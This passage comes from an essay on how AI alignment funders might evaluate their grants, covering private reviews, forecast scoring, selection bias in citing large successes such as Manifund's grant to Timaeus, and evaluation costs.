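A public verdict of failure can hurt someone who took a sensible risk with a small grant, particularly if the evaluator is wrong. For this reason, Sempere kept most of his reviews of individual grantees private and shared them with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful. However, this means outsiders can't check his ratings or learn from particular cases. A funder could publish full reviews of organisations and large grants, with the grantee's reply, but publish only totals for individuals.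 If there are very few grants, though, readers may be able to guess whose grants failed.

Programme officers might also avoid risky projects if they know somebody will count the failures. Scoring forecasts instead of successes reduces this problem. If a project fails, an officer who gave it a 10 per cent chance of success has a squared error of 0.01, while one who gave it 90 per cent has an error of 0.81. But officers could still improve their scores by funding projects whose results are obvious in advance, so the funder also has to consider how valuable the promises were.

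A few large successes may matter more than all the other grants together, and the share of successful grants would then be a poor measure of the portfolio's value. Sempere's table had no category for spectacular successes, so one grant could have produced nearly all the value without the table showing it. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", and gives its early grant to Timaeus as an example.

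If that one grant really is worth more than the whole regranting budget, the programme would have been worthwhile even if every other grant had failed. But the valuation is based on later funding, not research results, and Manifund chose this case after it had done well. A random sample avoids this selection bias, but if one grant in 50 is a huge success, a sample of 23 will miss all such grants about 63 per cent of the time. The funder should review every grant that somebody nominates as a large success, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how they turned out.

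Cost is the easiest objection to answer for large grants. At $150 an hour, 20 hours of an evaluator's time costs $3,000, which is 1.5 per cent of the $200,000 probe grant but 42 per cent of a $7,200 grant. For small grants, the funder could ask every grantee to fill in a one-page form and thoroughly check a random tenth of the grants, at an average cost of about $300 per grant. For a $160 million grant, 0.5 per cent is $800,000, enough for another team to repeat several important experiments.

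The value of an evaluation depends on what the funder does with the findings. Kostoff observed in 1995 that there was too little evidence to show that advanced evaluation methods led to better research than crude ones, and that many managers saw little to gain and something to lose. Alignment funders don't seem to have produced that evidence since. Before commissioning an evaluation, a funder can write down which results would change its next round of grants. If none would, it should not pay for the evaluation.
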